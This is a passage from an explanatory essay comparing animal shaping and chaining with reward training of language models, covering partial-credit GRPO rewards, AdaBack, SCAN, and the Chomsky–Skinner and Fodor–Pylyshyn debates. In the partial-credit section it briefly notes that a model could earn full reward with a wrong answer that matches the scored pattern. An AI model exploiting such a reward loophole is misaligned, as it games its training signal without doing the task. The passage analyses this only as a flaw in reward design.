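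Shaped networks also made far fewer errors than unshaped ones when trained with at most four pairs of letters between numbers and tested with up to 40. This is only partly length generalization, because shaping had already trained the shaped networks to remember a number across as many as 60 symbols. A test with 40 pairs, or 80 symbols, goes beyond that training, but one with ten pairs has only 20 symbols.

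Practicing the parts separately through shaping helped with some new pairs and hurt with others. When Krueger left the pairs AZ and CX out of training, both shaped and unshaped networks got roughly nine in ten of them right, and the shaped networks made fewer errors overall. Unshaped networks tended to mistake CX for a target, while shaped networks more often made that mistake with AZ, probably because two stages of their training had taught them to respond to whatever followed an A. When Krueger left out BZ and CY instead, shaped networks had error rates of 2.5 percent on BZ and 3.4 percent on CY, compared with 0 and 11.4 percent for unshaped networks.

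### Partial credit for a language model

Fu and Liu tested whether a language model learns to recombine better when it is rewarded for partly correct answers. Their exact-match reward is 1 for a completely correct output and 0 for anything else, so the model learns nothing from GRPO when all eight sampled answers are wrong. Partial credit can still rank those answers, much as a dog trainer can reward a step toward the cupboard.

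Their partial-credit reward is 0.1 times a primitive score plus 0.2 times a structure score. The primitive score is the share of the required primitives, such as JUMP, that appear anywhere in the output. The structure score is the share of positions that match after each distinct action is replaced with a placeholder, so that JUMP JUMP LTURN becomes *x*₁ *x*₁ *x*₂.

Suppose the correct output is JUMP JUMP LTURN and the model produces JUMP LTURN LTURN. Both primitives are present, which scores 1, and two of the three positions match, which scores 0.67. The reward is 0.1 + 0.13 = 0.23, out of a possible 0.3. However, as with the bicycle's bonus, the model can earn the full reward without reaching the goal. If the placeholders follow the order in which actions appear, LTURN LTURN JUMP would earn 0.3 because it has the right primitives and the right pattern, even though the actions are swapped.

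Fu and Liu compared both rewards with supervised fine-tuning on four benchmarks. Besides SCAN, they used COGS, which turns sentences into formal representations of their meaning, and GeoQuery and CFQ, which turn questions into database queries. All the reward-trained models first went through the supervised round that kept their training stable. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct outputs, averaged over three runs.

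| Test | Llama: supervised | Llama: exact match | Llama: partial credit | Qwen: supervised | Qwen: exact match | Qwen: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.88 | 18.49 | 23.44 | 18.41 | 22.68 | 21.81 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.03 | 71.52 | 70.74 | 78.06 | 79.13 | 78.76 |
| COGS | 81.12 | 83.90 | 82.88 | 82.09 | 83.23 | 83.15 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.36 | 52.48 | 52.07 | 73.65 | 75.27 | 77.90 |
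| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.21 | 45.92 | 46.17 | 28.21 | 32.14 | 33.76 |
| CFQ, average of three tests | 81.10 | 83.08 | 83.90 | 78.72 | 80.50 | 80.78 |

Both rewards beat supervised fine-tuning in every row, usually by a few points. Partial credit beat exact match in only six of the twelve comparisons. Its largest advantage was almost five points, for Llama on SCAN's longer outputs. On the same test, Qwen did slightly worse with partial credit than with exact match. Many of the other differences are under one point, which is too small to mean much with only three runs.

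Scores on SCAN's longer outputs stayed low even with partial credit, and accuracy fell further as the outputs got longer. Llama's outputs on this test contained 98 percent of the required primitives and matched 92 percent of the structure, but only 23 percent were completely correct. Most wrong answers would therefore have received nearly full credit by the end of training, so partial credit would barely distinguish a correct answer from a nearly correct one.

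Reward changed the kind of mistakes the models made. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the wrong answers of reward-trained models contained fewer three-token fragments common in the training data than those of supervised models. On CFQ, rewarding partial credit reduced these fragments further than rewarding only exact matches.

But the advantage of reward almost disappeared when Fu and Liu sampled ten answers per command on SCAN's longer outputs and counted a command as solved if any answer was correct. The supervised and exact-match models each solved 23.8 percent of commands, and the partial-credit model solved 24.4 percent. With one answer per command, they had solved 11.0, 18.6 and 23.9 percent, respectively. Reward mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers on the first attempt that the supervised model could already produce within ten.

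Partial credit may have added so little because shaping is most useful when the learner never produces the target behavior. Here, after the supervised round, the model already gave some correct answers that an exact-match reward could reinforce. Partial credit might matter more without that round, to get learning started, but in these results it did not consistently improve the model's ability to recombine what it had learned.

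## Chaining steps into a sequence

Shaping can get a dog to touch a cupboard handle. To open the cupboard, take out a ball and carry it over, the dog must perform three actions in a fixed order, with food only at the end. In the behaviorist account, each action changes what the dog sees or feels, and that change both rewards the action and cues the next one. For example, seeing the door open rewards the dog for pulling and signals it to take the ball.

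A stimulus that regularly comes before a reinforcer becomes a reinforcer itself. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*. An open door that regularly leads to food therefore becomes a reinforcer, as the toy noisemaker did in Skinner's dog lesson.

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, put this account into equations. Every situation *S* has a built-in value *u*(*S*), which is high for food, and a learned value *w*(*S*), which is its conditioned reinforcement. When the animal moves from *S* to the next situation *S′*, the learned value changes by

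Δ*w*(*S*) = α[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*)]

where α is the learning rate. The value of a situation moves part of the way toward the total value of whatever came next. A matching equation updates the value of each action, and the animal tends to choose the actions with higher values.

Suppose food is worth 1, everything else has a built-in value of 0, α is 0.5, and the dog happens to perform all three actions correctly on every run.

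| After run | Closed cupboard | Open cupboard | Ball in mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

On the first run, only the last situation before the food gains any value. On the second, the value of the open cupboard moves halfway toward 0.5, the ball's value after the first run. The food begins to strengthen the first action, pulling the door, only on the third run. With more runs, all three values approach 1.

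This is closely related to *temporal-difference learning*, a machine learning method that corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one in time. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same advantage and doesn't learn values for the steps in between.

Animals only partly fit the equation. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment in which animals learned that a light came before food, and then, without any food, that a tone came before the light. The experimenter then made the food unattractive, for example by letting the animals eat their fill. The animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. The tone had evidently gained a value of its own, as the theory predicts. But the light should have kept its value too under the equation, at least until the animals had seen it followed by the unattractive food. They seem to have remembered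 that the light predicted food, as well as how good the light was.

### Forward, backward or all at once

Value can't spread backward until the animal has reached the food at least once. Enquist and colleagues calculate that if there are ten possible actions at each of four steps, and any mistake sends the animal back to the start, it will need about 10,000 (10⁴) attempts.

Trainers can avoid this in two ways. In *backward chaining*, the trainer begins with the last step, putting the ball in the dog's mouth and rewarding it for carrying the ball over. The trainer then puts the ball in an open cupboard, and finally in a closed one. In *forward chaining*, the trainer first gives food just for opening the door, then only for opening it and taking the ball, and then only for the whole sequence. Either way, the dog learns one new action at a time. If a single reward is enough to teach an action,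 the four steps take about 40 attempts instead of 10,000. In *whole-task training*, the learner attempts every step each time, with help where necessary.

Experimenters have taught pigeons and monkeys arbitrary lists by forward chaining, so Dewey (2007), an online psychology textbook, is wrong that backward chaining is the only way to teach animals arbitrary sequences.

Researchers have also compared forward and backward chaining in people. In *A Comparison of Forward and Backward Procedures*, Weiss (1978) had ten university students each learn four chains of six links, two in each direction. All ten made fewer errors going forward. In *A Comparison of Forward and Backward Chaining Techniques*, Johnson and Senter (1965) ran three experiments with verbal sequences. The results generally favored forward chaining, as did those of *Ordering Behavior*, a Brazilian study of college students. *Ordering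 Behavior* suggests that forward chaining works better because it reinforces each response directly as the student learns it, and because people are used to learning verbal material from the beginning.

The difference disappears with practical tasks. US Army researchers taught technicians a 72-action procedure for preparing a missile, and according to Dewey, starting from action 72 was no better than starting from action 1. *Comparison of backward and forward chaining* reports three experiments in which participants built Lego models in 8 or 12 steps or assembled chess pieces. Everyone learned by both methods, in about the same time.

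Neither forward nor backward chaining is reliably better. Forward chaining has done better when students memorized arbitrary sequences, but that may not apply to other learners or tasks. These experiments counted errors and practice trials on the sequence itself, so they don't show which method would better prepare someone to use the same steps in a different order.

Whether to split a task up for practice seems to depend on how its parts fit together. An experiment cited in *Supporting Mathematical Argumentation and Proof Skills* suggests that separate practice suits tasks whose parts are difficult but loosely connected, while whole-task practice suits those whose parts are easy but need close coordination, such as releasing a car's clutch while pressing the accelerator.

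### Lashley's objection

In 1951 the Harvard neurophysiologist Karl Lashley argued that most skilled behavior can't be a chain in which feedback from each movement triggers the next. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues summarize his evidence in *The problem of serial order in behavior* (2007). People can still move when sensory feedback is interrupted. Pianists and typists make some movements too quickly for feedback from one to trigger the next. And people's mistakes often show that they had already planned later steps.

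In one later example, a sports announcer means to say "two outs and one run" but says "two out and one runs". The plural ending has moved to the wrong word, but the announcer pronounces it as the *z* that is correct in "runs", not the *s* in "outs". The speaker must have planned a plural before choosing its sound. Lashley called such plans hierarchical because a higher-level decision governs several smaller ones.

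The argument from speed is the easiest to answer, since one event in the brain could trigger the next without waiting for the fingers. Repeated elements are a bigger problem. Someone spelling "banana" aloud has to follow the first two "a"s with "n" and stop after the third, so the letter just spoken isn't enough to determine what comes next. Remembering more letters would solve this, but the speller would need the last four to distinguish the second "a" from the third. Enquist and colleagues point out that an animal could attach values to sequences of stimuli as well as to single ones, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the animal has less experience of each.

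Reward may still be able to teach a plan, since Lashley objected to a particular account of what people have learned. The philosopher Patrick Suppes later argued that reinforcement can produce the internal states that simple chains lack.

### Lists without a cue for each step

In the cupboard example, each step reveals the next. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, designed a task without this help, called the *simultaneous chain*. He reviews the results in *The Comparative Psychology of Serially Organized Behavior*. A monkey sees seven photographs at once on a touch screen, in new positions on every trial, and has to touch them in a fixed order. The screen stays the same after each correct touch, a wrong touch ends the trial, and the monkey gets food only after the seventh correct touch. A monkey that guessed without going back to an earlier photograph would succeed, on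 average, once in 5,040 trials.

Monkeys that had practiced on eighteen shorter lists took an average of 31.5 sessions to learn their first seven-item list and 12.25 to learn their fourth.

Monkeys that learn a list of photographs also seem to learn each photograph's position in it. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (1997) took two monkeys that knew four lists of four photographs and made four new lists, each with one photograph from each old list. In two of the new lists, every photograph kept its old position, and in the other two the positions changed. No photograph had ever followed any of its new neighbors, so a monkey that knew only which photograph follows which should have found all four lists equally hard. But the monkeys learned the lists with the old positions almost at once, in the minimum 120 trials in three of the four cases and in 180 in the other, and had difficulty with the changed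 lists.

In another experiment, monkeys that knew four seven-item lists saw pairs of photographs from different lists and had to touch both, starting with the one that came earlier in its own list. They were almost always right from the first session, and did about as well as with pairs from the same list. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013) found in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques* that monkeys could also transfer an order learned on simultaneous chains to a task of choosing between two items, and vice versa.

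These results count against simple chains, but animals may not need anything like a mental map of the list to produce them. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes two associative explanations for how animals perform on a related task. The animals first learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. When they then have to choose between B and D, which they have never seen together, they usually pick B.

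- In value transfer theory, B gains strength from having appeared with A, which always earned a reward, while D appeared with E, which never did.
- In the binary sampling model, the animal treats the new pair as one of three pairs, each a third of the time. If it treats it as B and C, it picks B. If it treats it as C and D, it avoids D and so also picks B. If it treats it as B and D, it has to guess. It therefore picks B in 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 of trials, or 83 percent, close to what many animals do.

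A similar explanation might account for how monkeys order photographs from different lists. If each photograph had a strength that depended on its position in its list, a monkey could order any two by comparing their strengths.

Monkeys' choices after they learn how two lists connect are harder to explain this way. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* describes monkeys that learned the orders ABCDE and FGHIJ separately. Without further training, monkeys in such experiments tend to go by position, which puts G, the second item in its list, ahead of D, the fourth. But after training on one more pair, E before F, these monkeys chose as if they had learned a single ten-item list, in which D comes before G. The extra rewards involved only E and F, so they shouldn't have changed the strengths of D and G directly.

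Pigeons know something about the order of the middle items in a list, though they may not represent it as monkeys do. Terrace thought they learned much less. After learning a five-item list, his pigeons did well on pairs that included the first or last item but were at chance on BC, BD and CD. He concluded that they followed a few rules, such as starting with A and leaving E until last. But his test suddenly replaced the full list with ten different pairs. When Colombo and Scarf mixed a few BC trials into ordinary trials with a four-item list, all four of their pigeons did very well.

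### Trained sequences that fell apart

A sequence can also break down after an animal has learned it, even though the rewards continue. Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that trained animals for shows, advertisements and museum exhibits, and had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

Keller and Marian Breland taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. A pig worked quickly at first. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coins on the way, root at them, toss them in the air and drop them again, until it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. One pig became so slow that it didn't earn enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help. A raccoon was supposed to put two coins in a box. Instead it rubbed them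 together and dipped them in and out, and the rubbing got worse although it never earned food.

Pigs root for food and raccoons rub and wash it, and the trained sequences gradually gave way to these habits. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. The simple theory of reinforcement predicts the opposite, since carrying the coins brought food sooner than rooting did. Conditioned reinforcement may have worked too well, with the coins preceding food so regularly that the animals began to treat them as food.

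Enquist and colleagues allow for instinct by letting an animal's genes make some actions more likely or some associations easier to learn. This could explain the pigs' behavior. But unless someone measures the animal's tendencies beforehand, such a model can be made to fit almost any training failure.

### Starting near the end of a solution

Teachers can apply backward chaining to reasoning by giving students a worked solution with the last step missing, then the last two, and so on. Results with people are as mixed as they are for other chains. According to *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*, one group of researchers found that removing steps from the end took less time, while another found that novices learned most when the first steps were removed first.

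For models trained by reward, there is a stronger reason to start at the end. Like Tong and colleagues' simulated learners, a model that has to get every step right seldom earns a reward on a long problem. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting each step right, it solves a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts, but if it is given the first nine steps and has to write only the last, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last step, the trainer can hide the ninth step too.

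Florensa and colleagues used this idea in 2017 to train simulated robots, starting them close to the goal and then gradually farther away. In 2024, Xi and colleagues applied it to language models in a method called R3, which cuts worked solutions at several points and trains the model to finish them. In practice, R3 trains on all the cut points at once instead of moving steadily backward.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaBack, a method that adjusts how much of the solution the model is given for each problem. Suppose the model is given the first 60 percent of a solution and writes several endings. If their average reward is at least 0.5, it is next given a randomly chosen share between 0 and 60 percent. If the reward is lower, it is given between 60 percent and the current upper limit for that problem. One time in ten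 it is given none of the solution, because it will have to work without one after training. Each ending continues to the final answer, where the reward is given, so unlike an animal the model doesn't need conditioned reinforcement.

Amani and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. The model receives 16 binary digits and writes two more for each one. The first can be 0 or 1. The second must be 1 if an odd number of these three digits are 1: the input digit, the digit just written, and the second digit from the previous step. A model that guesses gets the whole sequence right once in 65,536 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, a small Llama model trained with ordinary reward got no further than the 0.1 reward for writing the right number of digits. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 training iterations. With R3, it reached a reward of only 0.8 after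 more than 16,000 iterations.

The gains on mathematics problems were smaller. The table gives the percentage correct for Llama models with about one and three billion parameters, all of which first had supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

| Problems | 1B, ordinary reward | 1B, AdaBack | 3B, ordinary reward | 3B, AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (grade-school word problems) | 36.7 | 43.2 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
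| GSM8k in base 7 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| GSM8k, two problems joined | 6.9 | 11.3 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7.4 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| DeepScaleR (harder mathematics) | 7.1 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 12.5 |

AdaBack did better in eight of the ten comparisons. Without supervised fine-tuning, the gap was sometimes large. On the joined problems, the larger model scored 49.2 percent with AdaBack and zero with ordinary reward. But in that comparison only the AdaBack model had seen any worked solutions, so the difference isn't due to the order of training alone. AdaBack didn't help models that already solved nearly all the training problems after brief training with ordinary reward.

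The one-billion-parameter model also solved more GSM8k problems with AdaBack when it had many attempts at each. In Fu and Liu's result, by contrast, the advantage of reward nearly vanished with ten attempts. The gain with AdaBack suggests that the model learned to solve problems it would otherwise have missed, but doesn't show that it could recombine what it had learned. The base-7 problems use unfamiliar notation, in which 5 + 4 = 12, and the joined problems need longer answers, but Amani and colleagues report no test in which a model trained only on single problems had to solve joined ones.

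Several methods from 2026 vary where the partial solutions come from or how quickly they shrink. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes partial solutions from correct answers the model produced in earlier, compute-heavy rounds of sampling. *IRIS* (2026) turns each solution into a series of exercises, from writing only the last step to writing nearly the whole solution.

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts difficulty by changing the length of the revealed part, and tries to keep the model's success rate near 50 percent. This is roughly where GRPO has the most to learn from. With eight sampled answers, four right and four wrong give 16 right-wrong pairs to compare, while one right and seven wrong give only seven. Every few updates, the program measures the recent success rate and reveals more if the rate is below half or less if it is above. Harder problems get a somewhat longer start.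 Toward the end of training, the program reduces the revealed part to nothing.

Beliaev trained Qwen3 models on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and tested them without revealing any steps. With the same training computation, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 2.1 times as many new problems from the same collection as it did with ordinary GRPO, and one with 1.7 billion solved 1.6 times as many. Some of this gain may come from the worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which ordinary GRPO didn't use. But the method also beat one that revealed fixed portions of solutions, so adjusting how much is revealed seems to help too.

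Accuracy on AIME competition problems rose by a factor of 1.7, so the benefit extends beyond the training collection. But Beliaev didn't control which steps, or which combinations of steps, the test problems shared with the training problems. The models may have learned to join steps in new ways, or just to carry out familiar solutions more reliably.

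## The objection that reinforced habits cannot produce new combinations

A pupil can carry out a familiar solution without a mistake and still be lost when the problem looks slightly different. Max Wertheimer gave a well-known example in *Productive Thinking* (1945). He was a founder of Gestalt psychology, which explained learning by insight into how the parts of a problem fit together. He visited a class that had learned to find the area of a parallelogram by dropping perpendicular lines from the upper corners, extending the base, and multiplying the base by the height. The pupils solved several problems correctly this way. Then Wertheimer drew a parallelogram standing on a different side. Some pupils objected that they hadn't had that yet, and others drew the usual lines and didn't know what to do next. A five-year-old who had only just seen how to find the area of a rectangle pointed to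 the slanted ends as the trouble, asked for scissors, cut off one end and fitted it against the other.

Wertheimer gave no count of successes and failures, but the educational psychologist William Brownell worked more systematically. In 1935, he and Chazal tested several dozen third-graders who had drilled addition and subtraction facts in earlier grades, and asked them how they got their answers. Many were still counting or working from another fact. After another month of drill, they were faster but mostly used the same methods. Confirming a right answer apparently strengthens whatever method the child used, including counting on fingers.

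In *Meaningful vs. Mechanical Learning*, Brownell and Moser (1949) found that the harm from teaching steps without reasons depended on the method taught. About 1,400 third-graders learned to subtract with borrowing by one of two methods. Decomposition turns 52 − 27 into (40 + 12) − (20 + 7), while equal additions adds ten to both numbers and gives (50 + 12) − (30 + 7). Within each method, some classes learned the reasons for the steps and others learned only the steps. With decomposition, the classes that learned the reasons understood the method better and were more accurate. With equal additions, learning the reasons reliably improved only understanding. Among classes that learned only the steps, those taught equal additions did better.

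### Chomsky on stimulus, response and reinforcement

Almost every child learns, without a program of frames, to produce and understand sentences it has never heard. Skinner (1957), in *Verbal Behavior*, set out to explain speech with principles drawn from experiments on rats and pigeons. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, argued that these principles cover almost no ordinary speech if we take them literally, as they are used in the laboratory, and that if we take them loosely, they only rename what we already say about wanting, meaning and believing.

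In the laboratory, an experimenter can choose a light as the stimulus and check whether a rat presses the bar when it comes on. Skinner's example from speech was someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", a response he said was controlled by subtle properties of the picture. But the same person might have said that it clashes with the wallpaper or is hanging too low, and Skinner could then have named another property as the stimulus. Chomsky pointed out that we learn which property it was only by hearing the response, so this kind of account can explain any remark after it is made but cannot predict what someone will say.

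Skinner measured the strength of a spoken response by its probability, but he also counted loudness, speed and repetition as evidence of strength. Chomsky remarked that, by this standard, the way to impress the owner of a painting would be to shriek "Beautiful" repeatedly and without delay.

Of his technical terms, Skinner used *reinforcement* most loosely. He wrote that an author can be reinforced by readers centuries later, and that people talk to themselves because of the reinforcement they receive. Chomsky concluded that in such cases "X is reinforced by Y" just means that X likes or wants Y. He also cited evidence that learning doesn't need reinforcement in any stricter sense. Rats that had explored a maze without food made far fewer errors once food appeared than rats new to the maze. Young birds learn to follow whatever they see at a certain age. Children of immigrants pick up a second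 language in the street, including the accent, while their highly motivated parents struggle to learn it.

Chomsky's argument about new sentences doesn't depend on any of these definitions. A newspaper reader understands countless sentences that don't physically resemble any earlier ones, and notices misprints in them. A behaviorist could say that the reader generalizes from familiar sentences, but Chomsky replied that this only renames the problem unless someone can say how the sentences are similar. He proposed that speakers have internalized a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates the sentences of the language. Like Lashley, he held that the structure of an utterance isn't visible in the string of words.

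### Sentence frames and rules

Skinner had an account of how reinforced habits produce new combinations. He wrote in *Verbal Behavior* (the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extended edition) that a speaker who has learned "the boy's gun", "the boy's shoe" and "the boy's hat" may have "the boy's ___" available to combine with other words. Behavior analysts call a pattern with open slots like this an autoclitic frame. "Sentence frame" is a clearer name, since these patterns are unrelated to the frames of a teaching program. The introduction to the 2020 edition gives a more abstract pair, "X tickled Y" and "Y was tickled by X". It also describes the recombination of sounds. Someone who can already make the sounds of a language can usually repeat a new word after hearing it once, so nobody has to shape the word.

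Sentence frames can produce more than they might seem to. If whatever fills a slot can itself come from a frame, then "the boy's ___" and "the father's ___" yield "the boy's father's hat", and there is no longest phrase. But a set of nested patterns with restrictions on what fits where is already a kind of grammar, and the speaker has to learn the restrictions. Chomsky gave examples to show that the words and endings we can hear aren't enough to learn them from:

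- "Sheep provide wool" contains no fixed grammatical words or endings at all, but no other order of the three words is an English sentence.
- "Friendly young dogs seem harmless" has the same visible frame as "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", and only the first is a sentence.
- "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" looks like "marking papers can be a nuisance", but if we replace "can be", the first needs "are" and the second needs "is".

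A defender of frames can account for "Sheep provide wool" by allowing a frame that consists only of an order, such as noun, verb, noun. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" are harder to explain, because both begin with an "-ing" word followed by a plural noun. The speaker has to know that the artists are the nuisance in the first sentence and the marking is the nuisance in the second.

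Later Skinner added *rule-governed behavior*, in which a person follows a description of what to do instead of learning from the consequences. Someone asked to take the bread out of the oven when the timer buzzes will do it, although the buzzer has never been a signal for bread. The introduction to Skinner's book attributes this to a long history of following requests. That history plausibly explains why people comply, but it doesn't explain how they understand a request nobody has made before, so the explanation relies on the ability that was in dispute.

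### Which criticisms the behaviorists answered

The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale gave the fullest behaviorist reply eleven years later, in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970). Skinner had offered a hypothesis that speech obeys laws already known from the laboratory, MacCorquodale argued, and the lack of tests didn't make it wrong. This is a fair defense of the project, but it fits badly with the book itself, in which Skinner described the basic processes of verbal behavior as fairly well understood.

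MacCorquodale also objected that Chomsky had attacked outdated ideas Skinner didn't hold, such as the theory that a reinforcer must reduce a drive like hunger. The objection is partly right. Much of the evidence about rats and mazes concerned drive reduction, and Chomsky noted that Skinner rejected that theory. But if exploring can be its own reinforcement, the claim that learning needs reinforcement becomes very hard to test.

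The behaviorists had a better answer on stimuli than the review allowed. Several influences normally act on a remark at once. The introduction to Skinner's book gives the example of ordering coffee, which may depend on the smell, the menu, the waitress's question and another customer's order. An experimenter could vary these one at a time and see which ones change the response, instead of naming a cause after hearing it. That would make stimulus control testable, at least for simple remarks in a controlled setting.

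They did not answer the argument about new sentences. According to the same introduction, Skinner attempted no systematic analysis of English grammar and left much of the work of applying his concepts to the reader. *Grammar an Icelandic Saga* (2025), a post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, still describes a puzzle. "Mo is pushing Larry into Curly" is one of six ways to arrange three names in the same frame. The scene stays the same while the speaker talks, so something other than the scene has to prompt the right name in each slot.

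*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* observes that textbooks often present the dispute as a victory for Chomsky, and grants that Skinner overstated his case. Chomsky's alternative was also speculative. He proposed that children have a data-handling ability "of unknown character and complexity", possibly innate. Language models have since learned to write grammatical new sentences by adjusting weights to predict text, with no grammar built in. They need far more words than any child hears, and prediction isn't reinforcement, but they show that a slow process of correction can produce the ability to form new sentences. Suppes had replied to Chomsky's side with mathematics before these models existed.

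### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

The argument returned in the 1980s, when psychologists began to model the mind with *connectionist* networks, which consist of simple units that pass signals through weighted connections. These networks were the forerunners of today's language models. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought they had the same fault as habits. Their argument doesn't assume that people can produce an unlimited number of sentences, which a skeptic can dismiss as an idealization because nobody utters more than a finite number.

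People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this property *systematicity*. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals are systematic too, so that any animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

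They favored a *classical* architecture as the explanation. It builds thoughts out of reusable symbols by general rules, much as a computer program does. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, a rule that combines a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase can produce both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". A simple network might instead represent each sentence with its own unit, with no connection between the two. A trainer could then teach the network only one of the sentences as easily as both.

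A network that *can be trained* to be systematic doesn't satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why minds *must* be systematic, or at least always are. A modeler could build only networks that have both units, but would still have to explain the mechanism by which nature does so. Without such a mechanism, we should expect some minds to have arbitrary gaps, such as a mind that can infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about two or four people but not three.

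Connectionists gave several replies:

- *The picture of networks is too simple.* Paul Smolensky, Jordan Pollack and others represented a sentence as a pattern across many units, from which the parts can be recovered. David Chalmers trained a network to turn patterns for active sentences directly into patterns for passive ones, and it also worked on sentences held back from that training.
- *The argument proves too much.* Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a classical system. Chalmers replied that an argument from what single units can represent would rule this out as well.
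- *Classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either.* The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a program can have a rule that lets only John be the lover. It is still built from symbols and rules, but it has the gap.

I think neither side can ignore the last reply, because it means that whether a system is systematic depends on which rules it has acquired, and so on its history as well as its architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still respond to any successful network with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* sets out. If the network can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a classical system, it isn't an alternative to one.

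### Turning the argument into a test

By 1994 many networks supposedly met the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* argued that it was generally unclear whether they did. Part of the problem was how researchers tested them. The philosopher Robert Hadley pointed out in the same year that most of the networks had been trained on nearly every word in every position. Handling "John" as an object takes much less generalization if a network has been trained on "John" as both subject and object than if it has been trained on it only as a subject. To test whether a network can handle new combinations, an experimenter has to decide in advance which ones to withhold from training.

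Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did this on a large scale in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), which introduced SCAN. SCAN pairs each of 20,910 commands, made from 13 words, with one correct sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the standard kind for such tasks at the time, on different portions of the commands. The table gives the result of the best network on each test.

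| What training included | What the test included | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80 percent of commands | The other 20 percent | 99.8 |
| Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3 |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2 |

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", knows at once what "dax twice" means. The networks had learned "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice", but almost never got "jump twice" right. They did much better on new commands containing "turn left", because its action also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", which means turn left and then walk. The networks had the sort of gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn described, and which gaps they had depended on the training data. They scored almost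 perfectly on the random test, but that test was easy because almost every command in it closely resembled commands from training.

The length test withholds some combinations of words as well as long sequences. "Jump around left" takes eight actions, so "jump around left twice" can appear in training, but "jump around left thrice" is too long at 24. A network that fails on the "thrice" command may have lost track of its position in a long sequence, or it may never have learned to combine "around" with "thrice" for "jump".

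These 2018 results are for small networks. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues used a method called least-to-most prompting to get 99.7 percent on the length test with an OpenAI model. Given 14 examples in the prompt, the model first broke a command into shorter ones, then translated those in order, reusing its earlier answers. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, it got 16 percent. But the models that Fu and Liu trained with reward in 2026, without such a procedure, stayed below 25 percent on longer outputs.

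### Training on tasks that keep changing

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023). They kept a standard architecture, the transformer, which language models also use, but changed what the network practiced. Each training episode had its own small language. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean three times, so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. In the next, the words had different meanings. The network saw a few examples from the current language and had to interpret new instructions in it. Memorizing what "dax" meant therefore didn't help, and the network could improve only by getting better at working out meanings from examples and combining them.

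After training on 100,000 such languages, the network got 82.4 percent of instructions right on a test where 25 people averaged 80.7 percent. It also made similar mistakes, but this is less impressive because the training answers included simulated human errors. A version trained on SCAN got fewer than 1 percent of the "jump" commands wrong, but it got every command on the length test wrong. The training had varied what words meant but had never required longer answers than before.

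This comes close to the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. A network that treated every combination as a separate habit would do badly in each new episode, so training removes habits that don't recombine. But the architecture alone still doesn't guarantee that habits will recombine, and someone had to generate the languages. The network also learned from answers it was given rather than from reward, so the experiment supports a claim about the variety of training but doesn't show whether feedback of only "right" or "wrong" would have been enough.

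### Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have seen many combinations in their training text, so some researchers invent notation to keep a test new. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) taught 12 open models such notation through examples in the prompt. An asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A number sign after two words meant swapping them. The query "* Rich Humble #" required both operations, and the correct answer was "Proud Poor".

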